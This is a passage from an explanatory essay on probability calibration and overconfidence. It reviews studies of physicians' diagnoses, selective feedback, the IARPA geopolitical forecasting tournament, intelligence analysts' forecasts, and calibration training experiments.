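*Testing and Treatment Thresholds for Pediatric Pneumonia in the Emergency Department* surveyed 208 physicians, nearly all of them attendings. Half would test a child for pneumonia when the probability of disease reached 17.6%, and half would treat when it reached 66.1%. These thresholds are far above 6%, but the physicians could test or observe a child before treating, so not treating a child immediately was not necessarily a miss.

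When the physicians learned the probability calculated by a statistical model, the thresholds fell to 13.5% for testing and 58.0% for treatment. If they had been overestimating the risk, the model's figures should have made them less willing to act and raised the thresholds. In this group at least, the physicians seem to have been acting on something other than an inflated probability.

### Confidence on easy and hard cases

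A 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues found little sign that caution about a harmful missed diagnosis makes physicians less sure of difficult diagnoses and more willing to order tests. *Bold and Wrong*, from the medical insurer CRICO, summarises the study. The researchers gave 118 US physicians four written cases, two easier and two more difficult. Each case unfolded in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and definitive test results. After each stage, the physicians listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

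| | Easier cases | More difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence (out of 10) | 7.2 | 6.4 |

Accuracy was almost 50 percentage points lower on the harder cases than on the easier ones, but confidence was less than one point lower on a 10-point scale. If physicians used that scale to state probabilities, so that 7.2 out of 10 meant 72%, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones, though a rating is not quite the same as a stated probability. More confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests. On the harder cases, physicians asked for more reference materials, but according to CRICO they did not generally seek more tests or consultations.

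The choice of cases probably exaggerates the problem. A physician who is right in 70% of all the cases in which she feels 70% sure will be right much less often if researchers pick out the cases that usually mislead physicians, even though her judgement has not changed. Four cases also cannot show how well calibrated a physician is in ordinary practice. But the result shows that the physicians had little sense of which cases were difficult, and reducing their confidence uniformly would not correct that.

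*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which people read a case study in instalments. As they read more, the gap between their estimated and actual accuracy grew. More information about a patient can therefore make a physician more certain without making the diagnosis correspondingly more accurate.

### How outcomes go missing

Physicians may not learn how a case turned out because the patient moves away, changes doctors, or feels better and cancels the next appointment. A specialist may also correct a diagnosis without telling the physician who made it. If these gaps were random, they would do limited harm, because the remaining cases would still be representative. They are more damaging when the cases physicians learn about differ systematically from those they do not.

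Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski (1981), in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, studied how missing outcomes affect the way physicians order X-rays. The physicians relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not order one for every patient who had it. They relied more on signs that seemed to go with pneumonia in the patients they X-rayed than on signs that went with it across all patients, including those whose pneumonia they missed. The second set of signs predicted pneumonia more accurately. The researchers concluded that incomplete feedback may keep physicians ordering X-rays inefficiently.

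Suppose 1,000 patients come in with a cough and 50 of them have pneumonia. Fever is present in 200 patients, including 30 of the 50 with pneumonia. A physician who believes that pneumonia always causes fever X-rays only those 200. She finds 30 cases, all with fever, which seems to confirm her belief. The other 20 patients with pneumonia, 40% of the total, had no fever, and she sent them home. Unless some of them come back and tell her, she won't discover her mistake, and she will become more certain after seeing the next 1,000 patients.

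Ordering X-rays for only some patients might also help explain why physicians misuse normal findings. If a normal chest examination persuades a physician not to order an X-ray, she never discovers how often patients with normal findings have pneumonia, so she can learn the value only of findings that lead to tests.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, explain the difficulty as a mismatch between the cases people learn from and the cases to which they apply what they learned. In the example, the physician learns from feverish patients with X-rays but has to judge everyone who arrives with a cough. More experience helps when the two sets of cases differ only by chance, but it may not help at all when they differ systematically.

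Even when patients return, treatment changes the outcome, so a recovery may not show whether the diagnosis was right. Between 30% and 50% of patients whom clinicians first suspect of having bacterial pneumonia turn out not to have pneumonia or to have another cause for their symptoms, according to *Developing a diagnosis calculator to estimate the probability of bacterial pneumonia*. Suppose a physician prescribes antibiotics for 100 patients with suspected bacterial pneumonia, 40 of whom have something else that clears up without treatment. If nearly all 100 recover, she can't tell the 40 wrong diagnoses from the 60 correct ones by their outcomes.

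Successful treatment can also make a good forecast look wrong. If a physician correctly judges that each patient in a group has a 30% chance of deteriorating without treatment, and treatment reduces this to 10%, a researcher comparing the physician's forecasts with the outcomes will conclude that the physician overestimated the risk. The physician has to say whether the probability assumes treatment, and researchers have to score it accordingly. Rain forecasters don't have this problem because their forecasts don't affect the rain.

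Some medical forecasts get a clear outcome in nearly every case. In an intensive care unit, for example, the staff soon know whether each patient survived. *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* compared survival estimates from four groups of physicians with different levels of experience. All four groups appeared reasonably well calibrated, but the most experienced physicians did better overall, mainly because they were better at telling likely survivors from other patients.

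Complete outcomes may have helped these physicians, but the study did not compare them with physicians who lacked such feedback. The forecast can also affect survival. If staff withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, the patient's death will confirm their expectation.

### Success without skill

In a 1978 article, the decision researchers Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people are so confident in judgements that studies have shown to be poor. They considered cases where people act on a judgement and later evaluate it by the outcome. For example, a physician decides that a patient will benefit from a treatment, gives it, and sees whether the patient recovers. The outcome is an unreliable test of her judgement because the patient can recover for reasons that have nothing to do with her.

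Suppose 1,000 patients have an illness from which 90% recover without treatment. A doctor gives an ineffective remedy to 200 of them, whom he happens to choose at random, and does not follow up the other 800.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 treated patients | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| 800 untreated patients, never followed up | 720 | 80 | 90% |

The doctor sees 180 recoveries and 20 failures, and concludes that he knows whom to treat and how. He would need the second row to see that the patients he left alone did equally well. If he had told each treated patient that there was a 90% chance of recovery, he would have been perfectly calibrated but still wrong about what caused the recoveries. He could not discover that error by checking his calibration on the treated patients alone.

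A harmful remedy could leave him just as confident. If it reduced the recovery rate to 85%, he would still see 170 recoveries and only 30 failures. A remedy that raised the rate to 95% would give him 190 recoveries. Without results from untreated patients, or other evidence about how the illness usually goes, he cannot tell which of the three remedies he is using.

The useless remedy looks good because the base rate is high. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981), a review that restates the argument, adds the selection ratio, which is the share of cases in which a person acts. If the doctor can tell to some extent who will recover and treats only the 200 most promising patients, perhaps 190 of them will recover, compared with 710 of the other 800. His success rate rises to 95%, although the remedy still does nothing. If he treated everyone, the rate would be 90%.

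Actions can also make predictions come true. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will leave generous tips and gives those customers better service. Better service earns larger tips, so his predictions come true whether or not he can read customers. In their formal model, these influences together produced overconfidence in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions.

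Memory may make the problem worse. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments by the psychologist William Estes in which people remembered how many times an event had happened, not the share of occasions on which it had happened. A doctor who remembers 180 recoveries must also recall the 20 failures to work out his success rate. To judge the remedy, he also needs the outcomes of the 800 untreated patients, and he has no memories of those.

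People tend to neglect missing evidence even when they could work out what it must contain. In the economics experiment *What you see*, participants formed beliefs from numerical signals. Some saw every signal on the screen, while others saw only some but had equivalent information. The two groups' beliefs differed substantially. Participants whose first signal was high tended to end up with beliefs that were too high, and those whose first signal was low tended to end up too low. The pattern persisted despite some feedback. A physician's task is usually harder, because she cannot infer what happened to the patients she did not follow.

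### What it would take to learn the truth

The waiter could test his judgement by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he does not. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that this could cost him money if his judgement is sound. A physician who believes in a treatment faces a more serious conflict, since to test it she would have to withhold it from patients she thinks need it.

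When physicians choose whom to treat, following up the untreated patients is not enough to show whether a treatment works. Suppose a doctor gives a useful drug to the 200 sickest of the 1,000 patients, and 160 of them recover, compared with 140 who would have recovered without it. Of the other 800, who were less ill, 760 recover. In a complete record, the recovery rate is 80% with the drug and 95% without it, so the drug looks harmful even though it helped 20 more patients recover. The comparison in the earlier example worked only because the doctor had chosen patients at random.

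Randomised trials solve this problem for treatments by assigning patients to two groups by chance and following up both. But physicians mostly learn from a trial whether a treatment works on average. To learn how often her diagnoses are right when she feels 90% sure, a physician needs outcomes for her own cases, including those in which she took no action.

Physicians may also stop collecting evidence too early. Hogarth and colleagues discuss the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after a bad first experience and so never discover that it was unusual. A physician who stops prescribing a drug after two patients react badly could be right about the drug, but she can't check this against her later cases because none of those patients receive it from her.

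### Restoring the missing outcomes

An autopsy can reveal a disease that nobody suspected while the patient was alive, and it replaces a presumed cause of death with a much better-supported one. But autopsies cover only patients who die, and if physicians request them mainly in puzzling cases, they will learn little about the diagnoses they were most certain of, which are the ones they most need to check. Physicians also need a written record of what they thought at the time, because in hindsight they can come to believe that they suspected the truth all along.

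Audits of mammogram readers can recover a different group of outcomes, the cancers that readers miss. A reader soon learns what happened to the women she calls back for more tests, but a cancer she misses may be found months or years later, often at another clinic. Suppose two readers each screen 10,000 women, call back 700 and find 45 cancers. If an audit then finds that 5 of the women sent home by the first reader had cancer, and 30 of those sent home by the second, the first reader detected 90% of the cancers and the second only 60%. The audit has to trace the women who were sent home, because the two readers' results differ only among them.

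An audit cannot always show whether a radiologist missed a cancer. A cancer that appears two years after a mammogram was read as normal may have been visible on the original image, or it may have developed since. To tell the radiologist what, if anything, to do differently, someone has to re-examine the image, preferably without knowing that the patient later had cancer.

Some breast cancer outcomes reach clinicians without a special audit, but clinicians may still not learn from them. Further tests after a positive mammogram usually show whether the woman has cancer. But the attending physicians surveyed by Morgan and colleagues put the probability of cancer after a positive result at 50%, while the research estimate was 3% to 9%. Primary-care physicians may see too few positive mammograms to notice the true rate, or may better remember the patients who had cancer.

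Hospitals could also send later diagnoses back to the clinician who first saw the patient. An emergency physician might learn that a patient she had diagnosed with indigestion and sent home was admitted elsewhere with a heart attack. This would help her reconsider that case, but if the system reported only changed diagnoses, it could create a new kind of selective feedback. She would hear about her mistakes but not about the patients who went home safely, and might start to test too many people. To improve her calibration, the system would also have to report how many similar patients she had seen and how often she had been right.

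A quicker approach is to give physicians research findings that their own experience cannot supply. For *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan for the diagnosis of Pneumocystis*, researchers interviewed 25 intensive-care physicians about *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a fungal infection that affects people with weakened immune systems. They asked how common the disease was among such patients with acute respiratory failure, and how probable it was after each of two laboratory tests. The researchers then presented their study's results and interviewed the physicians again.

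| Estimate | Typical error before | Typical error after |
|---|---|---|
| How common the disease was | +16 points | +2 points |
| Probability after the PCR test, which detects the fungus's DNA | +22 points | −3 points |
| Probability after the beta-D-glucan test, which detects part of its cell wall | +27 points | −3 points |

Five of the physicians counted as experts because they had published on the disease or spoken at the research group's meetings. Like the others, they overestimated it and then improved. But the physicians may simply have remembered the figures they had just heard. The interviews do not show that they judged individual patients better or changed their treatment, and 25 people is a small sample.

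General information of this kind may not improve discrimination. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, a 1983 report on research for the US Office of Naval Research, describes an experiment in which eight academic experts on confidence answered 500 general-knowledge questions. They knew that people are usually overconfident, and they had lowered their confidence enough to remove the overall bias. But their calibration curves were as flat as those of untrained people, which means they were no better at telling which of their answers were likely to be wrong. A physician who learns that she overestimates the likelihood of pneumonia could likewise lower her estimates and still fail to recognise her difficult cases.

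The same report finds that warning people about overconfidence does not reduce it, but intensive training with personal feedback does. Asking people why their preferred answer might be wrong also helped in some experiments. A physician can do this before she knows the outcome, by listing the findings that do not fit her diagnosis. The evidence is mixed, however, since people in a later experiment who gave reasons both for and against their answers did no better.

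A diagnosis calculator computes a probability instead of relying on the physician's sense of it. The one for bacterial pneumonia starts with how common the disease is and adjusts the odds for each risk factor and test result. A strong risk factor multiplies the odds by 10, a moderate one by 3 and a minor one by 1.5. If 5% of patients with certain symptoms had the disease, a strong risk factor would raise the probability to about 34%. Two physicians chose the calculator's figures from published US studies. If those studies followed up only some patients, the calculator will repeat their errors, so its probabilities need checking against outcomes as much as a physician's do.

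## Political forecasters and intelligence analysts

A commentator who says only that a government "could well fall" is hard to prove wrong, because if it survives, she can point out that she never said it would fall. Physicians often don't learn the outcome of a case. Political outcomes are usually public, but the forecasts are not precise enough to compare with them.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting precise forecasts from people who advised or commented on politics for a living, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked them for the probabilities of a fixed set of outcomes, for example that a country's economic growth would stay within its recent range, rise above it or fall below it by a certain date. Exactly one of the outcomes had to happen, so Tetlock could score the answers in the same way as rain forecasts.

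According to Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, the experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. Their overconfidence exceeded 20 points for long-term forecasts in their own fields and was about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside them. These two groups of forecasts differ in time span as well as expertise, so comparing them does not show how much expertise contributed to the overconfidence. But people forecasting outside their specialism were no less accurate than the specialists, which suggests that the specialists' knowledge was less useful than they thought.

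The experts had little practice with probabilities, were not rewarded for accuracy and did not get prompt, clear feedback. They also resisted the feedback they got. As Friedman (2025) recounts in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Tetlock found that experts took full credit for judgements that looked wise afterwards and explained away their failures. For instance, an expert who wrongly predicted a coup could say that it had nearly happened.

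### The forecasting tournament

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a series of competitions to find better ways of forecasting world events. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023), five university groups could use any methods they liked, and the group with the best Brier score won. Tetlock belonged to one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years.

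Moore and colleagues, who worked on the same project, analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. The forecasters were mostly well-educated volunteers who were not chosen for their knowledge of the topics. They received a few hundred dollars a year at most, and many spent several hours a week on their forecasts.

IARPA chose questions that mattered to US policy and would have a clear answer, generally within a year. One asked whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. IARPA also tried to leave out easy questions, where the event was less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Forecasters had to give every possible outcome a probability, adding up to 100%, and could change their answers until the question closed. After the first ten questions closed, they could see their average Brier scores on a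 leaderboard, which the project updated each time another question closed.

On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. The gap is 2.1 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives it as 3%. They did worst when they claimed certainty. Only 84% of their 100% forecasts came true, compared with 90% of their 95% forecasts. Many of the failures were bold forecasts made soon after a question opened.

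As a question's closing date approached, the forecasters' confidence and accuracy rose together. In Oskamp's experiment, by contrast, people who read more of a case study became more confident but not much more accurate. The forecasters were much worse at judging their expertise, and those who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated. Moore and colleagues suggest that people can tell how much more they know than they did last month, but find it harder to compare their knowledge with other people's.

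Half a million forecasts on only 344 questions are weaker evidence than half a million independent forecasts would be, because one surprising election can make thousands of them wrong at once. If the forecasters mostly agreed with one another, luck in how the questions turned out could easily have moved their overall accuracy by 2 or 3 points. The gap of 2.1 points might therefore shrink or grow with a new set of questions. Comparisons between groups of forecasters are more reliable, because this luck affected all the groups.

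Moore and colleagues also compare the forecasters with meteorologists. In the last week before a question closed, the forecasters' average Brier score was 0.14, compared with 0.13 for next-day rain forecasts. This comparison is weak evidence of calibration because the two scores come from different sets of events. The forecasters' calibration curve, whose points lie close to the diagonal, is better evidence.

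### What training and teams changed

The project randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in a team, and to receive training or not. The online training took about an hour and came before the first forecast. It taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average different opinions, and to use statistical models where they could. It warned them about both overconfidence and excessive caution. Finally, they took a short knowledge test, stated how sure they were of each answer, and learned how accurate they had been.

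Teams had about 15 members, who communicated only through a website. The project encouraged them to explain their forecasts, share information and challenge forecasts they disagreed with. They did not have to reach a consensus, so each member could consider the criticism and still submit a different probability from their teammates.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
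| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training reduced overconfidence mainly by lowering confidence. Among people who worked alone, trained forecasters were 1.4 points less confident than untrained ones and 0.8 points more accurate, so lower confidence accounted for nearly two-thirds of the improvement. Untrained team members were right about 2 points more often than untrained people working alone, but they were also almost 1 point more confident. Teamwork alone therefore reduced overconfidence only slightly, and the reduction could have been due to chance.

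Trained teams were overconfident by less than 1 point. Working together gave them better information, and training kept their confidence from rising with it. Training and teamwork also both improved resolution in the first two years of the tournament, so training did more than make people cautious.

The effect of training lasted through the forecasting year. But forecasters with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one, even though they had seen many more outcomes and scores. Everyone received scores, so the experiment did not test how the forecasters would have done without them. Even those who worked alone without training were less overconfident than the 9-point average that Moore and colleagues cite from a review of earlier studies. Having to consider every possible outcome and knowing that someone would check their forecasts may both have helped.

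Other research has found that groups can make their members more extreme. Discussion may have helped here because, as Moore and colleagues point out, team members were not friends or colleagues and had no reason to work together except to make accurate forecasts. An analyst who disagrees with her head of department has more to lose. These results are therefore good evidence that peer scrutiny helps among near-strangers with a shared score, but weaker evidence that it helps in an ordinary office meeting.

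Some people were consistently better forecasters than others. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and 199 events over two years, found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* reports that effort did too, as people who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate. That may be partly because people who are good at forecasting enjoy it and spend more time on it.

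### Scoring real intelligence reports

The volunteers knew that the project would score every forecast. Intelligence analysts usually work without such scoring, and they write "likely" more often than "70%" in their reports. David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, and his colleague Alan Barnes compared the forecasts in such reports with what happened.

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) assessed 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East division of the Canadian government's intelligence secretariat and found that both calibration and discrimination were very good. Discrimination was better among senior analysts than junior ones, and better on easier questions. The analysts' remaining error was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their wording implied, and events they called unlikely happened less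 often.

In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) extended the work to 3,622 forecasts. They could convert the wording of 2,013 of these into numbers, and again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence.

The size of the underconfidence depends partly on that conversion. Suppose researchers read "likely" as 75%, and 85% of the events that analysts call likely happen. The analysts will look underconfident by 10 points even if they meant 85% and were perfectly calibrated. Discrimination depends less on the conversion, because it measures whether events called likely happen more often than events called unlikely, whatever number stands for "likely".

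Analysts also have a reason to be too cautious, since a minister will remember a confident warning that came to nothing. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, cite evidence that analysts were most underconfident when they were probably under most pressure to account for their forecasts. When an analyst writes "likely" but could have said "almost certain", the minister loses information that might have changed the decision.

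Friedman summarises two other studies of real intelligence judgements that disagree with the Canadian findings. Nicholas Miller examined 199 US judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons and found that the early ones were quite overconfident and the later ones better. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 US forecasts on a range of subjects and found overconfidence in some areas, underconfidence in others, and poor calibration overall.

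Friedman used surveys instead of reports to study a much larger group. He asked 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries to judge the chances that various statements were true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

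The officials had some relevant knowledge, since statements they rated as more probable were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. They were just as clearly overconfident when they answered in words, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

A Canadian analyst might spend days on a forecast about a region she knows well, and colleagues and managers may comment on it before it reaches a reader. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions on many subjects in one sitting, and nobody would blame them for a wrong answer. He describes the results as a measure of intuition, not finished analysis. Time, knowledge, review and fear of blame could each explain part of the difference between the groups' results, but their effects can't be separated because the studies differ in all four.

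### Knowing more or claiming less

Friedman tested about two minutes of training on a random group of officials. Before the survey, they read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials (lower is better). Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution. The trained officials still did slightly worse, on average, than someone who answered 50% to every question.

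Two minutes of reading could hardly have taught them much about world politics, so this result is unsurprising. It is harder to say whether longer training, with feedback on people's own judgements, gives them a better sense of when they are likely to be wrong or, like the reading, only lowers their confidence.

In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) ran an experiment that separates the two effects. They showed 84 students 100 slides of paintings and sculptures. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. Half the slides were hard and half were easy.

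The students then split into three groups. In the first, which received performance feedback, each student saw a calibration curve of their own answers and discussed it for a few minutes with an experimenter, who advised them to avoid extreme probabilities when they were unsure. The second group heard a 30-minute lecture on how to recognise each period, then took a practice quiz. Stone and Opel call this "environmental feedback", meaning information about the subject rather than about the student's judgements. The third group received neither. All the students then judged another 100 slides.

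| Slides and group | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, performance feedback | 18.8 points | 10.6 points | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Hard, art lecture | 17.6 points | 18.4 points | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| Hard, neither | 18.8 points | 16.8 points | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| Easy, performance feedback | 4.2 points | −2.2 points | 0.106 | 0.116 |
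| Easy, art lecture | 4.1 points | 11.2 points | 0.109 | 0.141 |
| Easy, neither | 4.9 points | 2.3 points | 0.112 | 0.135 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. Students who received it mostly stopped answering 0% or 100% and moved towards the middle of the scale. The lecture greatly improved discrimination on the hard slides, where the share of correct answers rose from 57% to 71%. On the easy slides, the group that had no training improved almost as much, so the lecture may not have caused the improvement. The lecture also clearly increased overconfidence on the easy slides. Stone and Opel think that the lecturer's confident rules made students believe they had learned more than they had.

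The lecture group ended with a lower (better) Brier score than the performance feedback group on both sets of slides, despite being more overconfident. They knew more, and their overconfidence would have been easier to correct afterwards than the other group's lack of knowledge, so it does not show that the lecture harmed their judgement.

Stone and Opel also describe an experiment in which Benson and Önkal gave football forecasters different kinds of feedback on their scores. Feedback on calibration improved the forecasters' calibration, but feedback on discrimination did not make them better at telling winners from losers. Learning that she is poor at this does not teach a forecaster what to look for in a team.

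Kelly and Mandel tested a three- to four-hour commercial course with 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course gave analysts repeated tests with feedback and taught them to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why. It also taught them to compare each judgement with a bet. An analyst who says she is 80% sure chooses between winning $1,000 if she is right and winning $1,000 on a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If she prefers the wheel, she should lower her confidence.

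Before and after the course, the analysts did two tasks about the populations of large cities. In one, they judged 20 statements that one city was larger than another, and said how sure they were. In the other, they gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Averaged over the tests before and after the course, they were overconfident by 34 percentage points on the ranges and underconfident by 12 on the statements.

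The course made them less confident on both tasks. Their ranges became much better calibrated, but they became more underconfident on the statements. They judged 80% of the statements correctly before the course and 76% afterwards, a fall that may have been due to chance. That fall alone would have made them less underconfident, so their confidence must have dropped by more than 4 percentage points.

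If the course had improved the analysts' sense of what they knew, their confidence should have fallen on one task and risen on the other. Analysts who improved more on one task should perhaps also have improved more on the other, but Kelly and Mandel found no such relationship. The experiment had no untrained group, so practice could explain some of the change. The course is also a likely cause, since it covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence. A course that covered both equally might work better.

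This kind of training could harm Canadian intelligence reports. If analysts say 75% for events that happen 85% of the time, and a course persuades them to say 65% instead, the squared distance from the true frequency rises from 0.01 to 0.04. Friedman advises officials to treat a judgement of 90% as closer to 60%, which makes sense for his survey respondents, given how they answer. Applying the same advice to the judgements of Mandel and Barnes's analysts would discard much of the information in them.

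An agency should therefore find out which way its analysts err before it trains them. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that the intelligence community has rarely tested its own training methods, and that some of them may reduce the quality of analysis. They offer this as a hypothesis, but Kelly and Mandel's results show one way it could be true.

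### When feedback has no effect

Feedback does not always lower confidence or improve calibration. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration of Confidence* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, who chose the larger of two cities and stated their confidence. One group learned after each question whether they were right. Another also received a score for each answer, based on a version of the logarithmic scoring rule designed to be easier to understand, and learned after each block of questions whether they were over- or underconfident. Neither group became better calibrated than people who received no feedback.

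Martin and Mandel acknowledge that other researchers found benefits from training with the same scoring rule. They wanted a method that could reach many people without an experienced teacher. An app like the one in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2024) has the same appeal. But Martin and Mandel's results suggest that a good score display is not enough. Stone and Opel's students had someone to explain their curve and tell them what to change, and Friedman's officials read in plain words that they should be less certain.

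In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022), participants saw past inflation figures from unnamed countries and forecast the next one. Those who then learned the true figure became less overconfident and less prone to forecast too much inflation, and both improvements lasted after the feedback ended. But feedback after every forecast also made forecasts more erratic, which cancelled out the gain in accuracy.

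Niu and Harvey's review of earlier research suggests one reason for the mixed results. Outcome feedback has tended to help when all the questions are of the same kind, but not when they are unrelated. Someone who has overestimated inflation in ten countries can lower their forecast for the eleventh, but getting a question about a composer wrong is little help in answering the next one about rivers. This can't be the whole explanation, because Martin and Mandel's questions were all of the same kind and feedback still failed.

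Surprise may also matter. Stone and Opel describe an experiment in which Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who saw the answers lost their overconfidence on the next 30 questions and became, if anything, slightly underconfident. In another experiment, people who received feedback on a vocabulary test became more overconfident, presumably because they felt they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel suggest that the effect of feedback on overconfidence depends largely on how accurately it shows people how well they are doing.

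People also seem to learn most of this lesson at once. More feedback did not help Niu and Harvey's forecasters further, and the tournament forecasters did not become better calibrated with each year. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training, most of the improvement came after the first of eleven sessions. This makes sense if people are learning to be less sure in general. Learning which judgements to doubt should take longer and would show up as better discrimination.

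### Is overconfidence a statistical artefact?

Some psychologists doubt that experiments like these show a real bias. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in people's judgements can make them look overconfident. Suppose a forecaster's underlying beliefs are perfectly calibrated. She is 60% sure on half the questions and 80% sure on the other half, but each number she writes down is randomly 10 points too high or too low.

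| She writes | Her underlying belief | Share that prove true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 60% or 80%, equally often | 70% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% |

A forecaster whose calibration curve is too flat looks overconfident when she writes 90% and underconfident when she writes 50%, even if her average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%. Stone and Opel therefore measured overconfidence as the difference between those two averages, which they say this problem does not affect.

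That measure is safer, but noise can still distort it. A forecaster who has no idea which of two answers is right should give each 50%, but random error might make her write 60% or 40% for one of them. Researchers who count 40% for one answer as 60% for the other, as Stone and Opel did, will record her as 60% confident every time, although she is right only half the time. The tournament's measure has the same weakness, because it uses whichever outcome received the highest probability. Such noise could explain some of the small gap that Moore and colleagues found.

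Whether the cause is noise or bias matters little to someone who relies on the forecasts. If only 80% of the forecaster's 90% claims come true, a general planning an operation should read her 90% as 80%. The cause matters more for training. Advice to be less confident would pull all her answers towards the middle, including the 50% ones that were already too low, while averaging several of her judgements would reduce the noise.

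Noise cannot explain all overconfidence. As Moore and colleagues describe it, later work involving Budescu and Wallsten concluded that overconfidence is not so easy to explain away. Friedman's survey also provides a test. He asked some officials for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110%.

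Random errors that were as likely to be too high as too low would leave the total at 100%. Friedman also could not have produced the result by choosing misleading questions, because a fact that makes one version of a statement seem too probable should make the reverse seem too improbable. The officials apparently found it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. This bias is distinct from overconfidence, and the tournament guarded against it by making forecasters give a probability to every outcome.

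Gerd Gigerenzer and others raised a different objection in the early 1990s, about how researchers chose their questions. Suppose a person assumes that the more famous of two cities is larger, and this is true 75% of the time. If she says she is 75% sure, she is well calibrated for cities in general. But if a researcher who likes surprising questions mostly picks pairs in which the more famous city is smaller, the person will look badly overconfident. Niu and Harvey report that overconfidence shrank greatly when researchers drew questions at random from all those of a given type.

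Overconfidence also appears in tests of perception and movement, where it is harder to argue that the questions are misleading, although it is smaller there than in the original studies with general-knowledge questions. Even if the questions are misleading, comparisons between trained and untrained groups still hold when both groups answer the same questions, as they did in Stone and Opel's experiment.

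The objection is strongest against absolute figures from surveys. Friedman's 57% might have been higher with a random sample of the statements that officials judge in their work. IARPA deliberately chose hard questions, which should have made its forecasters look more overconfident than usual, so their small gap is more impressive. Mandel and Barnes took their forecasts from reports that analysts had written for their readers, rather than from a researcher's list. This may help explain why the experts in their study turned out to be underconfident.

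### Clear questions and important ones

A forecasting tournament needs questions that will have a definite answer by a set date, such as whether a rival power will hold a naval exercise before June. A president may care more about whether that power is becoming hostile. Analysts who are good at the first kind of question are not necessarily good at the second, and they might also spend too much time on the questions that earn them a score.

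The studies partly answer this objection. IARPA selected its questions for their relevance to policy. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* found that the Canadian analysts were as skilful in their key judgements, the conclusions presented as most important in their reports, as in their other forecasts. So the analysts did not owe their scores to trivial predictions. But the researchers could not score 1,609 of the 3,622 forecasts, about 44%, and nobody knows how good those were.

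Organisers can also break a vague question into several clear ones. Signs of a growing threat might include troop movements, military spending and the recall of ambassadors, and forecasters can give a probability for each. Someone still has to decide how much these signs matter, and a tournament doesn't score that decision.

Questions about the effects of a policy are even harder to score. In 72 of the tournament's 344 questions, forecasters gave probabilities under two different conditions. One question asked how likely North Korea was to carry out a nuclear test if the United Nations extended its sanctions list, and how likely if it did not. IARPA could score only the forecast for the condition that came about. A government that always chooses sanctions will therefore never learn whether its analysts were right about the alternative.

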